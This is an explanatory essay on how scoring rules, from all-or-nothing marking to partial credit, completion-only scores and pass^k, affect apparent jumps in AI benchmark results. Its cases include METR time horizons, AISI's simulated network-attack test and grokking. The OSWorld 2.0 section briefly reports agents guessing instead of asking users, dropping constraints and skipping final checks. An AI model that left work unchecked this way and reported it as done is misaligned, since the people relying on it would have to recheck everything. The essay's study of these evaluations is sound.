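Vietnam's school-leaving examination uses a rule between all-or-nothing and proportional scoring. Since 2025, most of its papers have contained four questions that each ask candidates to judge four statements as true or false. Four correct judgements earn 1 point, three earn 0.5, two earn 0.25 and one earns 0.1. These questions carry 4 of the 10 points on a paper.

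If a candidate judges each statement correctly with the same independent probability, the average marks per question under three rules are:

| Statements judged correctly | All or nothing | Vietnamese scheme | Proportional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The official scheme bends the curve in the same direction as all-or-nothing marking, but less. Someone who guesses by flipping coins also scores much lower under it than under proportional credit.

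Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, tested eight models on 632 items from 21 of these papers in 11 subjects and marked them by the official rules. On the true-or-false questions, they compared the result with what proportional credit would have paid for the same answers. Five of the models did as follows:

| Model | Statements judged correctly | Official marks per question | Marks withheld per question |
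|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6% | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.5% | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6% | 0.597 | 0.159 |

The strongest models lose about 2% of their proportional marks and the weakest about 21%. Nguyen and colleagues stress that accuracy does not determine the loss, since Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B and still lost more. At Sonnet 5's accuracy, a model could score anywhere from 0.869 to 0.932 per question under the scheme, depending on whether its mistakes are spread out or concentrated.

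Accuracy is still a good rough guide. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between accuracy and marks withheld is about −0.9. The benchmark has fewer than a hundred true-or-false questions, so the difference between 0.020 and 0.024 is only one or two answers.

If errors were independent, InternVL3.5-8B would have scored about 0.593 per question, almost exactly what it did score. Qwen3.5-27B would have scored 0.860 but actually scored 0.884, which suggests that its mistakes were somewhat concentrated in a few questions.

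The paper's case for strict marking is that it is how an institution "declines to pay for knowledge it cannot rely on". The choice of marking method can affect a candidate's standing. Proportional credit would have put Qwen3.5-27B at the 90th percentile of the 481,293 people who took the 2025 History paper, while official marking put it at the 77th. These percentiles are coarse because marks move in quarter-point steps, and near the median a single step shifts a candidate by several percentiles.

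On a short test, a rule that favours complete answers also rewards luck in how correct guesses are grouped within questions, so the candidate who knows more does not always score higher. On the 2026 Biology paper, Qwen3.5-27B got 11 of 16 statements right, the same number as a fixed string of answers that the researchers entered without reading the questions. The string happened to get two questions completely right and earned 2.35 points. The model earned only 1.75, because it got three statements right on three questions and two on the other. Proportional credit would have given both 2.75.

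### Strict and partial scores for the same answers

Changing the strictness of a score often has little effect on how models rank. *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, some of which have several correct options. Its main score gives credit only for choosing exactly the correct set. Its partial score divides the number of correct options chosen by the number of options that are chosen, correct or both. If A and C are correct, choosing A, C and D scores two thirds, and choosing all five options still scores 40%. Partial credit raised scores by a median of 9.2 points on questions about a single video and 18.3 points on questions about several videos. The models' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98.

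The paper concludes that its findings do not depend on the strictness of the metric. That is reasonable for comparisons between models, but it doesn't settle anything about sudden jumps, because a ranking ignores the distances between scores. Three models could score 1%, 3% and 60% under exact match and 30%, 55% and 90% under partial credit. Both metrics rank the models in the same order, but only the exact-match scores appear to show a sudden jump.

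*SPM-Bench* (2026), a microscopy benchmark, prevents models from earning marks by ticking every option. A model that picks only correct options gets credit for the share it found, but one wrong pick reduces its score to zero. This favors picking too few options over picking too many. If three options are correct, a model that picks just one of them gets a third of the marks, while a model that picks all three plus a wrong one gets none.

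Model rankings can change completely when the rule for judging answers correct changes. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) scored twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, using both strict text matching and another language model as a judge. The rank correlation between the two methods was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with twelve models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under strict matching, but the judge accepted 93.9% of the answers that strict matching had rejected.

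Both scores are all-or-nothing, so their disagreement isn't about partial credit. Strict matching can reject "19,000 crore" because the reference reads "Rs. 19,000 crore", although the amount is the same. Pall could not establish why this affected some models more than others. Longer answers did not explain the difference after adjusting for the task and the model, and the models also had different output length limits.

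Exact match is so sensitive to wording that it could produce a jump by itself. If the larger models in a family start writing answers in the expected form, exact-match scores will rise steeply even if the smaller models already gave correct answers in other forms. Digit counts and edit distance would only partly correct for this, since they also compare the answer with one way of writing it.

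## Long tasks scored only on completion

An agent is a language model that acts through many steps, such as clicking buttons, running commands and reading the results. Many agent benchmarks give credit only for a finished task, so the arithmetic of exact match applies to steps as it does to tokens. Suppose an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, its step accuracy, and any mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the agent finishes a task of L steps with probability p^L.

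### How step accuracy limits the length of a task

The same formula gives the longest task, H steps, that an agent can finish with a chosen probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy p | Steps finished with 50% probability | Steps finished with 80% probability | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | below 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 90% |
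| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a marginal gain on a test of single steps, but it removes nine errors out of ten and makes the feasible task ten times longer. When p is close to 1, H for a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

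If the error rate per step keeps halving at regular intervals, the length of task a model completes 50% of the time grows exponentially, while step accuracy seems to level off. Step accuracy has to rise from 97.9% to 98.9% for that length to double from 32 steps to 64, then to 99.5% for 128 steps and 99.7% for 256. Each doubling needs only about half the accuracy gain of the one before.

Scoring a fixed-length task only on completion is like scoring a long answer by exact match, so adding steps makes the completion rate rise later but not more steeply. An agent that gets 95% of steps right finishes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time and would probably score zero on an ordinary test.

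### A task that needs no planning

Sinha and colleagues tested these ideas on a task so simple that only its length should make it hard. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge and the plan, so the test measured only how reliably the model carried out the plan.

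The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Their whole-task score required every step so far to be correct. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning in writing first.

All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first step, so a one-step test would have shown little difference between them. On longer tasks, larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, finished fewer than half its runs without a mistake once the task reached 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would not have dropped below half until 69 turns, and dropping below half at 15 turns corresponds to a constant step accuracy of about 95.5%.

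However, step accuracy fell as the task went on, either because the text was getting longer or because the models' earlier mistakes were causing new ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

With no errors in the history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were still less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. This drop was smaller in larger models and nearly disappeared in those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy on turn 100 fell further, even in those large models. The paper calls this self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so errors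 in the history make more errors likely.

This effect did not appear in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, whose accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern. Leaving their earlier reasoning out of the history may also have helped. Hiding the history from models that did not reason first reduced the effect, while asking them to check their answers did not fully remove it.

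Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, lowers average step accuracy but not the completion rate, because a run without mistakes has no errors for the model to copy. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right until its first mistake and 50% after that. Its average step accuracy on a ten-step task is 76%. The p^L formula would predict a completion rate of 0.76^10, or 6%, but the true rate is 0.9^10, or 35%. If a model can go back and repair its mistakes, self-conditioning can also lower the completion rate by making repairs less likely.

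The researchers also looked for the largest number of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. With it, some leading models of 2025 did far better:

| Model | Longest sum | Constant step accuracy this would require |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
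| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's longest sum is 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, though the step accuracies in the last column differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Those accuracies are notional, since a model can split a sum into parts instead of working through it one number at a time. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and often several correct plans.

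### A simulated attack in 32 steps

"The Last Ones", a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, all different, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reached the end. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5.

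| Model | Average steps completed | Attempts finished | Finish rate if step accuracy were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, version tested first | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | on a chart only | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | on a chart only | 3 of 10 | – |

AISI published the average steps for the last two models only as lines on a chart, without exact figures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had to read values off that chart to include later models in its index of cyber abilities.

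Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, so the ability seems to appear with that model when only finished attempts count. However, Opus 4.6 had already completed 50% of the steps on average, and Mythos Preview raised the average to 69%. That is a large improvement, but a score of zero for Opus 4.6 doesn't show how far it got.

The last column of the table assumes that every step has the same chance of success, p, and that a failure ends the attempt. The average number of completed steps is then p + p² + … + p³². If that average is 16, p is about 0.9533, and the chance of completing all 32 steps, p³², is about 22%. An average of 22 steps gives a 46% chance.

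Both models finished less often than that, but with ten attempts each, the shortfall could be chance. A model with a true finish rate of 22% would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time, and one with a rate of 46% would finish three or fewer about 25% of the time. The difference between three finishes and six could also be chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons.

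Uneven steps are still a likely reason for the shortfall. If 16 easy steps led up to one that the agent could never pass, it would average 16 steps and never finish. If half its attempts failed immediately and the rest went all the way, it would also average 16 steps but finish 50% of the time. An average of 16 is therefore consistent with any finish rate from zero to 50%. The first version of Mythos Preview met a barrier like the one in the first case in AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", where it got stuck in one part and never finished. The newer checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts.

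Most of the six-step difference between the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 averages came from the three runs that Mythos Preview finished. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total. Its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps, only about two more than the average for Opus 4.6.

An attempt can also end because the agent runs out of compute. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when the average number of steps completed was still rising. An agent that fails a step can often try again, so its chance of passing that step depends on how much of its token budget is left, and a single per-step accuracy describes it poorly.

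### One model, two scores on OSWorld 2.0

Mixing the two kinds of score can create the appearance of a jump in capability when none occurred. The XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among untidy receipts, react to an email that arrives partway through and ask the user about an inconsistency.

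The first OSWorld marked tasks as passed or failed. That was adequate for tasks of about two minutes, but on long tasks, pass/fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that achieves nothing and an agent that misses only a final check. OSWorld 2.0 therefore has an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, which its scoring program compares with the final state of the computer. The benchmark reports both task completion and a partial score. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a task counts as complete only if its final score is 1, while the partial score is the average over all 108 tasks.

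The paper's best result came from Claude Opus 4.8, and *Qwen-CUA* (2026) later reported both scores for two more models. The last column below follows from the other two:

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% | 37% |

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for that model and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These appear to be partial scores. Comparing 72.6% with the 20.6% from June would suggest that performance had more than tripled in three months. But Opus 4.8's partial and completion-only scores on the same tasks differ by 34 points, about two thirds of the apparent 52-point gain.

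The remaining 18 points separate the partial scores of two models from different developers, tested in different set-ups. OpenAI's figure comes from what it calls latency simulations, while Opus 4.8 had up to 500 steps and its maximum amount of reasoning. Tools can also differ. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* can run text commands inside the test computer, whereas most official baselines only click and type on the screen. OpenAI's own two figures, which are 7 points apart, make a fairer comparison.

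Astra's partial score doesn't determine its completion rate. A model could average 72.6% by finishing nearly three quarters of the tasks and scoring zero on the rest, or by passing about 20 of the 27 checkpoints on every task and finishing none.

The p^L formula also fails here. If each of 27 checkpoints had an independent 54.8% chance of success, Opus 4.8 would complete about one task in ten million, but it completed one in five. The tasks clearly differ widely in difficulty for the model, and checkpoints within a task tend to succeed or fail together. For instance, an agent that picks the wrong receipt could get the amount wrong everywhere it appears. Length still matters, since completion fell towards zero on the longest tasks while partial scores stayed high.

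### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. This is the constant-step model with minutes in place of steps. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as its half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

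The model makes a prediction that is easy to check. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long as the 50% horizon:

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

For the models in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise in the data. For Opus 4.5, it was nearly eleven times shorter. Both measurements are from METR's original set of tasks.

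Differences between tasks can explain much of this. An agent might have a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard half of a test's tasks and 50 hours on the easy half, with the same range of task lengths in both. Within each half, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32. For the whole test, the 80% horizon is about 22 minutes and the 50% horizon about 2 hours 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. The 80% horizon is short because failures on the hard tasks soon bring the overall success rate down to 80%. The 50% horizon is much longer because the agent still completes nearly all the easy tasks at lengths where it fails almost all the hard ones.

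OSWorld is a rougher example. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, and the median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes people about 48 times as long. If the model had the same half-life, and so the same constant failure rate, on both benchmarks, it would complete 0.835 to the power of 48, or 0.02%, of the longer tasks, but it completed 20.6%. The benchmarks differ in more than task length, so this only shows that one failure rate cannot describe both.

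Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains how far the argument from differences can go. METR fits a curve of the form

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how fast success declines. The 80% horizon on this curve is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. If the ratio is a quarter or less, then β is at most 1, and a suitable mixture of tasks with constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve. The ratio for Opus 4.5 corresponds to a β of about 0.58. It therefore counts against a single failure rate shared by all tasks, but each task could still have a constant rate of its own. On METR's curve, only a ratio above a quarter would rule that out.

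Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change. The rate is constant if the curve's parameter k is 1 and falls as the task continues if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, with most near 0.6, and human test-takers had a k of about 0.37.

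Hamilton's results are good evidence that a single half-life doesn't fit the data, but much weaker evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. This is because a k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, the same as the mixture of easy and hard tasks above. In that mixture, each task's failure rate is constant, and the overall rate falls only because successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy half. Ord had pointed out this effect in a footnote to his first paper. He is also puzzled that the k estimated for Opus 4.5 was ordinary, when its two horizons seemed to imply a lower one, and he suspects noise.

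The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. With a constant failure rate, an agent's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data almost equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. The 99% horizon is therefore very uncertain, although many jobs require at least that reliability.

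### Succeeding every time

Some evaluators make completion stricter by requiring an agent to finish the same task several times. The measure pass^k is the probability that all of k independent attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with tau-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. It is the opposite of pass@k, which needs only one success in k attempts. Two agents with the same ordinary score can differ greatly on both:

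| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 94% | 6% |

To estimate pass^k from n attempts, evaluators divide the number of ways to choose k successful attempts by the number of ways to choose any k attempts. On AISI's 32-step test, the first version of Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts. This gives 3 successful pairs out of 45 possible pairs, so its pass^2 is 7%. The newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10, which gives 15 successful pairs and a pass^2 of 33%. It finished twice as many attempts as the first version, and its pass^2 is five times as high.

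If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in all of k attempts at a task as in one attempt at a task k times as long. Requiring repeated success therefore delays the rise in a score, just as extra steps do. It also tests Ord's original model better than the 80% horizon does. Four successes out of four on a 15-minute task should be as likely as one success on an hour-long task, so the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding all four times should be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. This holds even if some tasks are much harder than others, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length and the attempts are independent.

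The measured reduction is smaller. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes shortened the horizon by a factor of only 2.33 on METR's original tasks and 2.39 on the newer set. Agents repeat their successes and failures more consistently than constant rates would predict. Zhao also cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that in 83% of the sets of attempts at METR's tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent.

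Zhao analyzed METR's data and found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For the five leading models in the original data, the rate appeared to rise instead. In the newer data, that result depended on whether METR had timed people doing the tasks or estimated how long the tasks would take them.

The failure rate would be expected to rise if agents lose track of long tasks, as the smaller models did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. But the same results could mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than the time humans need increases. A fault in the testing system shared by several attempts would also make their results agree too often. Zhao's conclusions depend on assumptions about independence and difficulty that he cannot confirm from the data. AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though he says he checked the proofs himself. He suggests running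 agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, which would separate a rising failure rate from differences between tasks.

### When only a finished task will do

Completion is the right score if one missing part makes the rest worthless. A score of 99% would overstate the value of software that passes 99 of its 100 tests but charges some customers twice. If an agent fills in every box of an expense claim correctly but never submits it, the claim pays nothing.

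Partial scores are more informative if somebody else can finish the job. If an agent clearly stops after 22 of 32 steps, a person may need to do only the last ten. But if it reports success with 1 of 27 details wrong, the person has to check all 27. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often left work that needed this kind of checking. They dropped constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors.

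Whether to require repeated success depends on how serious a failure is. An agent that books flights correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making 100 bookings without a mistake. A travel agency should judge the agent by the 99% if it can cheaply correct a bad booking, and by the 37% if it cannot tolerate a single mistake.

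## Jumps that remain when the score is smooth

If an all-or-nothing rule caused a jump, the jump should disappear when researchers score the same answers by degree, but some reported jumps remain. Wei and colleagues found some under BLEU and ROUGE, but these were weak evidence because those scores can also hide early progress. Other work relies on loss, the probabilities of the answer options, and measurements inside the network, which are less open to that objection.

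### A turning point in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They used 3 trillion tokens for each of the two smaller models and 2.5 trillion for the largest. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and recorded each checkpoint's loss and its scores on twelve benchmarks.

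Checkpoints with equal loss scored about the same, whether they came from a small model trained on more text or a large model trained on less. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Poor resolution can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU, because with 14,042 questions a guessing model's score has a standard error of less than 0.4 percentage points.

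For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers also plotted the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability turned upwards at about the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score was already improving by then, as critics of emergence would expect if accuracy were hiding progress, but Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't progress on the task, because a model can also improve its Brier score by becoming less confident. A model that knows nothing can score 0.75 on four-option questions by giving every option 25%, and the checkpoints did better than that only after the turning point.

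Du and colleagues use the same argument against Schaeffer and colleagues, who had made LaMDA's jumps disappear by rescoring its answers with the Brier score. They count four tasks in that comparison, one more than the survey cited earlier, and suspect that the published scores are divided by the number of options. If so, a model that gave every option equal probability would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.19 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smaller models' smooth improvement could then come mostly from their probabilities becoming less extreme. Wei and colleagues explained the changes in LaMDA's log-probabilities the same way.

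This objection rests on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues calculated their scores. Also, a Brier score worse than an even split would earn doesn't prove that a model knows nothing. Suppose a model knows 20% of the answers on a four-option test and puts all its probability on a random option for the rest. It gets 40% of the questions right, yet its Brier score is 1.2. On MMLU and C-Eval, however, accuracy before the turn was also at the level of guessing, so those checkpoints were no better than chance at choosing the right answer.

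The evidence for the turning point comes mainly from three training runs. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on up to 500 billion tokens each, but none scored clearly above chance on the four benchmarks. They scored GSM8K only by exact match, so that rule may explain the flat stretch there. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of training text and their tokenizer.

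The turn on multiple-choice tests may happen because models learn to answer in the required format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives this explanation for jumps on MMLU. But in Du and colleagues' experiment, scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and GSM8K has no options to choose from. Du and colleagues think difficulty explains the difference, since RACE supplies an article that contains the answers, while MMLU requires knowledge from many school and university subjects.

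### Whether a bend against loss is a jump against scale

Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher training loss lack and models with lower training loss have. If η is the loss at the turning point, their formula for the score above guessing is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss L falls. Among models that read the same amount of text, loss depends on the number of parameters N:

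L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ is again the floor, while N₀ and α are constants. The score therefore starts to rise when N passes

N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A turning point in loss thus becomes a turning point in model size. But the formula doesn't require a leap there, only a change of slope. Imagine a floor of 1.7, a turning point at 2.2, and a test on which accuracy gains 10 points for every further 0.1 off the loss. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in size halves the loss above the floor:

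| Size relative to the turning point | Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 3.70 | 25% |
| One tenth | 2.70 | 25% |
| Equal | 2.20 | 25% |
| 10 times | 1.95 | 50% |
| 100 times | 1.83 | 63% |

Accuracy bends upwards here, but it gains only 25 points over the first tenfold increase in size and about half as much over the next. If it gained 30 points for every 0.1 drop in loss, accuracy would rise from 25% to 100% over the first tenfold increase, with the same bend. The steepness depends on f, and Du and colleagues describe the rise after the bend as gradual.

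Their result is therefore better evidence of unpredictability than of sharpness. A forecaster with only the checkpoints whose loss was above 2.2 would have seen accuracy at chance, with no trend to extrapolate. The probability of the correct option would not have helped much, because its trend changed at about the same point.

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against training compute, the three models no longer shared a curve on most tasks. The ability therefore does not appear at a single amount of compute, even among models that learned from the same text.

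### The kink in LaMDA's loss

Wei and colleagues' loss curves for LaMDA support both sides of the dispute. Loss fell on all six tasks, even where the ordinary score was flat. One task had only 32 questions, so its curve may be noisy.

Loss can also fall unevenly. In his later defence of emergence, Wei compares two tasks with written answers. On a modified form of arithmetic, he finds the loss curve slightly smoother than the ordinary score. On transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the model turns phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, he points to "a large kink" in the loss curve.

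Loss has no pass mark to cause such a kink, and the kink also conflicts with a simple power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size removes the same share of the loss, so the curve gets flatter when size is plotted on the usual logarithmic axis. For example, a loss that falls from 4 to 2 over one tenfold increase falls only from 2 to 1 over the next. On transliteration, loss instead began to fall faster. A mixture of easy and hard questions may explain some of the accelerating pass rates under PassUntil, but it can't explain this result, because an average of loss curves that all get flatter must get flatter too.

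Differences in training data are another possible explanation. According to Wei and colleagues' list of models, the five LaMDA models with 1.1 to 29 billion parameters were each trained on 132 to 142 billion tokens, the 69-billion-parameter model on 292 billion, and the largest on 674 billion. LaMDA's scores began to rise sharply at the 69-billion-parameter model, where the amount of text also more than doubled. If a shortage of text had been holding back the models just below that size, loss could have started to fall faster when the shortage eased. Plotting scores or loss against training compute would not fully correct for this, because the same compute can be divided differently between parameters and text.

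Differences in the amount of training data cannot fully explain the jumps in the ordinary scores, because GPT-3's transliteration score also rose sharply at around the same scale, and all the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens. But the published loss curves cover only LaMDA, so the kink in them shows that learning sped up on this task in one model family, not that size was the reason.

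### Sudden changes during training

Some abrupt changes happen while a single network of fixed size is training, and researchers can watch these far more closely than a jump between two large models. A well-known case is the formation of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If "Mr Dursley" has occurred earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time "Mr" appears. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that these heads form over a short stretch early in training. At the same time, the models' ability to use earlier text improves sharply and the loss curve has a visible bump.

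Loss can also fail to show gradual learning at all. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on a puzzle called sparse parity. The input might be 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn from examples which three matter, out of 19,600 possible sets. Partial knowledge doesn't help, because a network that has found two of the three numbers and multiplies them together is right exactly half the time, no better than guessing.

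Most of the networks showed no visible progress for a long time, then their error fell rapidly to zero. Two results suggest that they were not simply searching at random until they got lucky. In a random search, every attempt has the same chance of success, so some runs should have succeeded almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million trials. The time a network needed also depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on which examples it received.

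Their explanation is that each training step slightly strengthens the connections to the numbers that matter. Windows on Theory, a blog post that Barak wrote later, shows the weights on those numbers growing more gradually while error and loss drop abruptly. One of the network designs makes it easy to see why. It multiplies several weighted sums of the inputs together. If each of three sums gives its relevant number a weight of w, the correct product enters the output with a weight of w³:

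| Weight on each relevant number | Weight on the correct product |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 |

This is the same multiplication as in p^L, but it happens inside the network, so scoring the answers more smoothly can't remove it. The long plateau isn't inevitable, since error fell steadily from the start in two of the designs that Barak and colleagues tried.

Grokking, the late switch from memorising to a general rule, involves a similar delay. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, so that 100 + 50 makes 37. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right. It did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Loss on those pairs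 also stayed high before it fell.

The researchers then worked out how the finished network does the sum. It converts each number to a position on a circle and adds the two as rotations, so totals above 112 wrap around. It does this at five main frequencies, each with a different step size around the circle, and the five signals reinforce each other at the right answer. Removing these frequencies reduced the network to chance performance, while removing all the others improved its performance slightly.

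Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure it earlier in training. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, to test how well the new method works by itself. Excluded loss removes those frequencies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this shows how well the network does from memory alone. Both measures changed continuously before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The method had formed by then, and the jump came as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers.

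No one could have used these measures to predict the jump the first time. Researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how networks work. Grokking also requires conditions that are uncommon in language models. Nanda and colleagues' network went through the same few thousand examples up to 40,000 times and did not grok without regularization such as weight decay. In Du and colleagues' corpus, 93.4% of documents appeared only once, but they suggest that a language model might still master some patterns, such as addition, long before it has learned the rest of its text.

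### Gradual learning with a sudden effect

Windows on Theory compares emergence to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Her jumps get steadily higher with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Measuring her failed jumps could show the progress, just as token edit distance can show progress in wrong sums. But in sparse parity and grokking, the network's answers to new questions show almost no sign of progress, so finding it requires examining the weights.

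That difference matters because the claim that emergence is a mirage depends on a score that makes the same outputs look gradual. When every reasonable score for the outputs changes abruptly, the behaviour has changed abruptly, even if the weights moved a little at a time. All networks learn through many small changes to their weights, so gradual change inside a network doesn't by itself show that a jump in behaviour is unreal. A person using the clock network would get nearly useless answers before the jump and nearly perfect ones after it.

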